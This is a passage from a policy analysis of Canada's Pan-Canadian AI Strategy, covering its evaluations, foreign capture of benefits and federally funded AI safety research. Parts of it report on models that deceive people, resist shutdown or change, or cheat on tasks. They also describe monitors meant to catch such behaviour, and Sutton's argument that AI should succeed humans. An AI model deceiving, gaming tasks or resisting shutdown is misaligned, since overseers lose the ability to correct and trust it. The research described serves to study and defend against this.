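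A second difficulty is that other programmes funded similar things. The granting councils fund AI research, the provinces fund the institutes, and at least half a dozen other federal programmes support companies that develop or use AI. In 2021, 293 of 340 Canadian AI businesses had received funding that did not require them to give up shares, typically from governments or start-up accelerators. If one of these companies did well, several programmes might have contributed.

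ISED's evaluators recognized this problem in both evaluations, but addressed it only by asking people involved how much the strategy had mattered. The companies leading cluster projects gave the most useful answers. Of those that responded, 38 percent said their project would not have gone ahead without the money. The other 62 percent said they would have continued with a smaller project, fewer staff or a delay averaging 1.7 years.

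Neither evaluation had a comparison group, although one was probably available. Since the institutes could not meet the demand from smaller companies, ISED could have compared those that got help with similar ones that did not. It could also have compared how many Chairs left Canada with how many professors without the award left from the same departments. These comparisons would have been flawed, because the institutes choose people and companies they expect to succeed, but still better than asking only the recipients.

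The case that the strategy made a difference is strongest for the Chairs, because the award goes directly to people whom other employers want and pays for students who might otherwise have no funding. The case is weaker for the business programmes, where the money is spread thinly and the companies have other sources of support.

### The Accenture study

The most favourable assessment came from the consulting firm Accenture. CIFAR commissioned the study, and the list of contributors includes Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy. Chowdhury, Hakim and colleagues (2020), in *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report*, credited the strategy with helping to create a flourishing AI industry. Their main evidence was what had happened in Canada since 2017:

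- foreign direct investment in information and communication technology rose by 50 percent in two years, from $16.5 billion to $24.8 billion;
- more than 45 companies invested in AI research labs;
- annual funding for AI start-ups rose 2.3 times, to more than US$600 million in 2019;
- Canada climbed 20 places to fourth on an index of the migration of people with AI skills.

These changes followed the strategy's launch, but most have other possible causes. The investment figure covers the whole technology sector. Google, Facebook and DeepMind opened or announced their Canadian labs in 2017, when almost none of the strategy's money had reached CIFAR. The strategy's announcement may have encouraged them, but they probably came mainly for the researchers who were already there.

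The study's own data also show that the number of AI firms in Canada grew faster before the strategy existed than after, which does not fit the study's conclusion. The number doubled from 179 in 2014 to 364 in 2016, but grew by only 26 percent from 2017 to 2019, from 498 to 626. Funding per firm was rising, however, so the industry was still getting stronger.

In an appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues fairly describe their work as an "initial discovery exercise" based on public sources and CIFAR's internal data. However, ISED's first evaluation repeated several of their figures as evidence of the strategy's results, including those for foreign investment, research labs and start-up funding. The two documents therefore support each other less than they appear to.

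### Do the benefits leave Canada?

The main criticism of the strategy is that Canada pays for the research and other countries profit from it. This complaint has three versions, about companies, graduates and patents, and the evidence differs for each.

The evidence on companies is fairly good, though much of it consists of examples. Microsoft bought the Montreal start-up Maluuba in January 2017. Chowdhury and colleagues cited Element AI, co-founded by Yoshua Bengio, as a Canadian firm that was growing by buying others. The following month, the American company ServiceNow announced that it was buying Element AI. ISED's second evaluation says that many Canadian firms sell their intellectual property or move abroad, and that American companies dominate the purchases. In 2022–23, 62 percent of venture capital investment in Canada was foreign.

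The evidence on whether graduates stay in Canada is poor. Cohen writes that two-thirds of software engineering students in 2015 and 2016 left to work abroad, mostly in the United States. These students finished before the strategy began, and most software engineers are not AI researchers. He adds that a significant portion of people with AI doctorates leave within a year, but gives no number. American technology workers earn 46 percent more than Canadian ones, so graduates have an incentive to leave.

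The migration index, however, ranks Canada fourth for the net movement of people with AI skills. Both claims could be true, since Canada could attract many skilled immigrants and still lose its best graduates. The index, which uses LinkedIn profiles, would not detect that difference in quality. Neither ISED evaluation tracked where the institutes' graduates went.

ISED also did not find out who owns the patents. In the second survey, 23 percent of Chairs said they had been granted patents and 11 percent said they had licensed their intellectual property. The evaluators report that 68 percent of the Chairs' intellectual property was filed abroad, but this does not establish foreign ownership, because Canadian owners often file in the United States to protect their inventions there. Cohen cites research showing that American universities' technology transfer offices supported patent filings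 at nearly twice the Canadian rate in 2012 and three times the Canadian rate a decade later. This suggests that Canadian universities are bad at commercializing research, but it covers all fields and does not show who ends up with AI patents.

People at the institutes gave Hemmadi several replies in 2022. Garth Gibson of Vector rejected the idea that the profits flow unfairly to foreign firms. Hemmadi notes that 35 of the 46 industry sponsors in Vector's annual report were Canadian. Cam Linke of Amii said that Hinton, Sutton and Bengio were still training students while working for American companies, and that most of those students would join or start other firms locally. Strome argued that the researchers publish their work openly, so Canadian companies can use it as freely as foreign ones. Sutton, who then worked mainly for DeepMind, said that Canada had "an amazing deal" and that DeepMind's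 Edmonton lab was part of the tax base.

Sutton's argument has held up worst, because DeepMind has since closed the lab. Strome is right that anyone can read a published paper, but companies with more money and computing power are better placed to use it, and few of those are Canadian. Linke's claim is the most important of the four, since training people was the strategy's original purpose. It would also be easy to test, because chairs supervised only 310 graduates in 2023–24 and the institutes could look up where each one works.

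## What has the strategy done for AI safety research?

The strategy has never had a programme for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It has contributed mainly indirectly, by paying professors who have since taken up the subject, often with grants from elsewhere.

The strategy's contribution to AI safety research is easy to overstate because the same people and organizations are also involved in safety work with separate funding. CIFAR runs the strategy's research funds and a grant programme for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body with separate funding. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, sits on the council that advises that grant programme. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known safety researcher at the institutes, holds an AI Chair, but donors and two governments pay for his safety organization, LawZero.

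### What the strategy paid for

The strategy's founding goals covered the ethical, policy and legal implications of AI but did not mention the dangers of highly capable AI systems.

The Chairs were free to study those dangers anyway. People interviewed for ISED's second evaluation said that stable, flexible five-year funding let researchers change direction quickly, for example to work on safety. In the accompanying survey, 65 percent of Chairs said CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research. The evaluators did not count how many Chairs had moved into safety.

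CAISI's grants are better evidence of the strategy's effect on safety research. All ten projects in the first round, in June 2025, included at least one AI Chair, as did three of the four alignment projects funded in February 2026. When the government decided to pay for safety research, the strategy was already funding many of the people who could do it. The grant rules may partly explain the pattern, since CIFAR's ordinary Catalyst Grants require recipients to work with a Chair. A later competition for social scientists and humanities scholars had no such requirement, and only two of its eight winning teams included a Chair.

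ISED's evaluators also recommended that the department "explore approaches" to giving CIFAR dedicated support for its international work on responsible AI, which CIFAR was paying for from its own budget. The recommendation was mild, because the department could follow it without spending anything.

### The CAISI Research Program

The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 as part of an international network of publicly funded safety institutes. CAISI belongs to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and its job is to fund research and inform policy (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). It has no regulatory power. Canada also had no general AI law for it to enforce, because the government's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

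CIFAR received $27 million to run CAISI's independent research programme. The programme's directors are Catherine Régis, a health law specialist at the Université de Montréal and Mila, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and Vector. Both hold AI Chairs. A research council advises them. Its members come from the three institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia.

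The rules for the 2026 sociotechnical grants, which fund work on AI's effects on people and institutions, show how CIFAR chooses projects. In CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, the call for proposals, the council and outside experts score applications on five criteria:

- potential impact on society, 35 percent;
- originality and significance, 25 percent;
- the applicants' research record, 15 percent;
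- feasibility, 15 percent;
- a mix of disciplines on the team, 10 percent.

The low weight on past record should help newcomers, which makes sense for a programme trying to build a research community. A drawback is that the most heavily weighted criterion is a project's social impact, which reviewers have to guess before the work begins.

CIFAR had announced four groups of grants by March 2026. The table draws on Lowey and CIFAR's call for proposals, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

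| Announced | Grants | Amount for each | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst Grants | $100,000 for one year | $1 million |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks | Up to $700,000 over two or three years | $1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Four Alignment Project grants | $165,000 for one year, with a possible second | $1.32 million |
| March 2026 | Eight sociotechnical projects | Up to $70,000 a year for two years | $1.12 million |

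About 16 months after CAISI's launch, the total is at most $4.8 million, or 18 percent of the $27 million. The two networks, on court evidence and language, probably received the full $700,000 each. With the ten Catalyst Grants, that would equal the $2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports for 2025.

### What the researchers are studying

Papernot and Régis said in February 2025 that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and bias, rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This was narrower than the programme CIFAR described, which was to address both short- and long-term risks.

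Many of the first ten projects fit the directors' description. Matthew Taylor of Amii and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference. Mijung Park, also of Amii, is working on ways to stop image generators from producing explicit content or reproducing private data they were trained on. Alán Aspuru-Guzik of Vector is designing safeguards for automated chemistry laboratories, including a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box.

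Three of the ten were closer to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gillian Hadfield of Vector is using debates between AI agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. Sheila McIlraith, also of Vector, wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that an AI agent must follow and a person can read.

The third is Bengio's project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. It uses generative flow networks, a method that he helped to invent. Many training methods push a model towards the single highest-scoring answer. A generative flow network instead learns to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. If R(z) is the score of an explanation z, the network aims for

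P(z) = R(z) / (sum of the scores of all possible explanations).

An explanation that scores twice as high should come up twice as often, and less likely explanations should still appear sometimes. This would be useful in a safety monitor. If an AI agent asks for access to a file, the most plausible explanation may be harmless, but the monitor should also consider an unlikely and dangerous one. Scoring is the difficult part, because a network that gives high scores to convincing but false explanations will produce many of them. Brooks describes the long-term aim as a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

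#### The Alignment Project

The February 2026 grants moved the programme further towards alignment. They are Canada's part of the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million led by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the fund's other backers. CAISI pledged up to $1 million through CIFAR for Canadian research. This money covers the first year of all four projects but a second year for only two.

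Each Canadian project will receive at most $330,000 over two years, well below the fund's maximum award of $1.8 million when Canada joined (Government of Canada, 2025). Recipients also get computing resources and expert support.

Bei Jiang of Amii is trying to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million requests, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, but a service handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 100. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

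Statisticians in other fields have ways around this problem. One is importance sampling, in which testers choose cases more likely to go wrong and then adjust the result for how rarely those cases occur in normal use. Jiang's project will apply such rare-event methods to language models, where researchers seldom use them. If it works, developers could compare two models that both pass every ordinary test. But the estimate can miss a type of failure nobody thought to look for.

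Linglong Kong, also of Amii, is studying what to do when a model starts to misbehave after release. It may learn to cheat on its tasks, or drift from its intended purpose without the user noticing. Kong will test whether further training on only a few examples can reliably correct these problems while the model is in use. A negative result would suggest that developers need more fundamental safeguards.

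The other two projects are at the University of Toronto. Zhijing Jin, a Chair at Vector, is using game theory to look for provable limits on what groups of AI agents will do. Yonatan Kahn is using simulated particle physics data to study how models learn. Because the researchers know exactly how the data were produced, they can check whether a model has found the real pattern. Kahn's work is basic research, and any benefit for safety is probably some way off.

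#### The sociotechnical projects

In March the programme returned mostly to AI's effects on society. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight projects. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey voters several times to find out whether repeated conversations with the same chatbot change political attitudes more than a single conversation does. Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia and her partners will test a model of AI governance led by Indigenous communities.

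Clemens Possnig of the University of Waterloo and two colleagues are looking for fairer ways to decide what values a language model should follow. One option is quadratic voting, in which casting one vote on an issue takes one credit, two votes take four and three take nine. People can show that they care strongly about an issue, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last.

By a rough count, eight of the 24 projects are about aligning or controlling AI systems: three from June 2025, the four in the Alignment Project, and Possnig's. None studies human extinction directly, but methods for detecting deception or measuring very rare failures would be useful whether the harm was fraud or a catastrophe. The directors' early distinction therefore matters less for technical work than it first appears to.

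There are few results to judge so far. Davidson's account of the programme's first year describes the projects' aims but reports no findings. The first Catalyst Grants were due to end in mid-2026, while the alignment projects run until at least early 2027. The sociotechnical teams' first reports to CIFAR are not due until 2027.

### Bengio, LawZero and the International AI Safety Report

Bengio's largest safety project is LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 in response to signs that leading AI models were learning to deceive people and resist being shut down or changed. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Scientist AI will have no memory or goals of its own, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. The lack of goals is meant to remove any reason for it to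 deceive people, though it is not yet clear that a system without goals can be useful.

Mila incubated LawZero, and many of LawZero's researchers have ties to the institute, but it is a separate organization that began with US$30 million from donors. A later grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

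In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced much larger public funding of up to $300 million for LawZero. Canada's share is $150 million and Germany's is 100 million euros, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open a Berlin office and secure computing capacity in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

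Canada's $150 million is more than five times the budget of CIFAR's safety programme, and nearly three-quarters of the $208 million allotted to CIFAR in phase two for ten years of AI work and other research programmes. The government is therefore risking a lot of money on one organization and one technical idea. This may be justified, because small university grants cannot pay for the computing needed to build and test a system like Scientist AI.

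The money also complicates LawZero's claim to independence. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure. If the full amount arrives, Canada and Germany will have provided about six times as much as the donors had.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in 2026. The report is an international project outside the strategy, but it has shaped Canadian funding. Papernot and Régis used the first edition to choose their early topics, and CIFAR referred applicants for the sociotechnical grants to the same edition to see which risks CIFAR had in mind.

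Bengio has unusual influence over safety research in Canada. He leads the organization with the most federal safety funding and the report that guides CIFAR's grants, and he has received one of those grants. He also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. His expertise explains much of his influence, but researchers who disagree with his approach have few comparable sources of Canadian funding.

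### Other safety work and disagreement at the institutes

Each institute does some safety work of its own. Mila's AI Safety Studio is developing safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots. Vector tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Davidson presents both as achievements of CIFAR's safety programme, but the 12 projects announced in 2025 appear to account for all the money awarded that year, so it is unclear who paid for the Mila and Vector work. Amii has a Trust & Safety programme, led by Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac. Amii (2026) describes its role as working on the basic science needed to make AI reliable.

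The institutes' founding scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warn that AI could cause human extinction. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

Richard Sutton of Amii thinks such fears are misplaced. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* and in later interviews, he argued that AI will eventually take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He reasons that humanity has no single authority that could stop AI development, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He compares advanced AI to humanity's children, who should be free to find their own way.

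Sutton's argument is weakest where it moves from predicting that AI will become more powerful than people to saying that we should welcome this. Even if the prediction is right, that does not mean people would be treated well, which is Bengio's main concern. Sutton's view matters here because the strategy has funded both sides of the argument. It supports AI research in general, including work that makes systems more capable, and has never required the institutes to take a position on the risks.

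### The new money for CAISI

AI for All gives CAISI another $50 million. This is nearly twice what CIFAR received for its safety programme, though it is unclear how the money will be split between research grants and CAISI's work inside government. The plan was less definite about rules for AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*, found no concrete timetable for safety regulation.

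Governments were turning from safety towards AI adoption when CIFAR announced its first safety grants in June 2025 (Karadeglija, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). Solomon, the AI minister, spent much of his first months in office urging companies to use AI. By September 2026, researchers from large AI companies were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and safety had moved back up the government's agenda.

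That month Solomon brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of the most advanced models. On 13 October, Canada and Britain renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises regular exchanges between the two countries' safety institutes on what advanced models can do and how to test them. The governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing. The statement includes no new funding.

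Safety is still a small part of federal AI spending. The table compares the main safety commitments with other items in AI for All.

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI Research Program at CIFAR | $27 million |
| New money for CAISI in AI for All | $50 million |
| Canada's share of LawZero's funding | $150 million |
| The institutes' commercialization programmes | $130 million |
| Regional AI programmes | $500 million |
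| AI for All, total | $2.3 billion |

The three safety commitments come to $227 million, and two-thirds of that is for LawZero. CAISI's new funding is about 2 percent of AI for All's total and a tenth of the amount for regional programmes, which help companies adopt AI and bring products to market. On 13 October, the government announced that the regional money was available and renewed the partnership with Britain.
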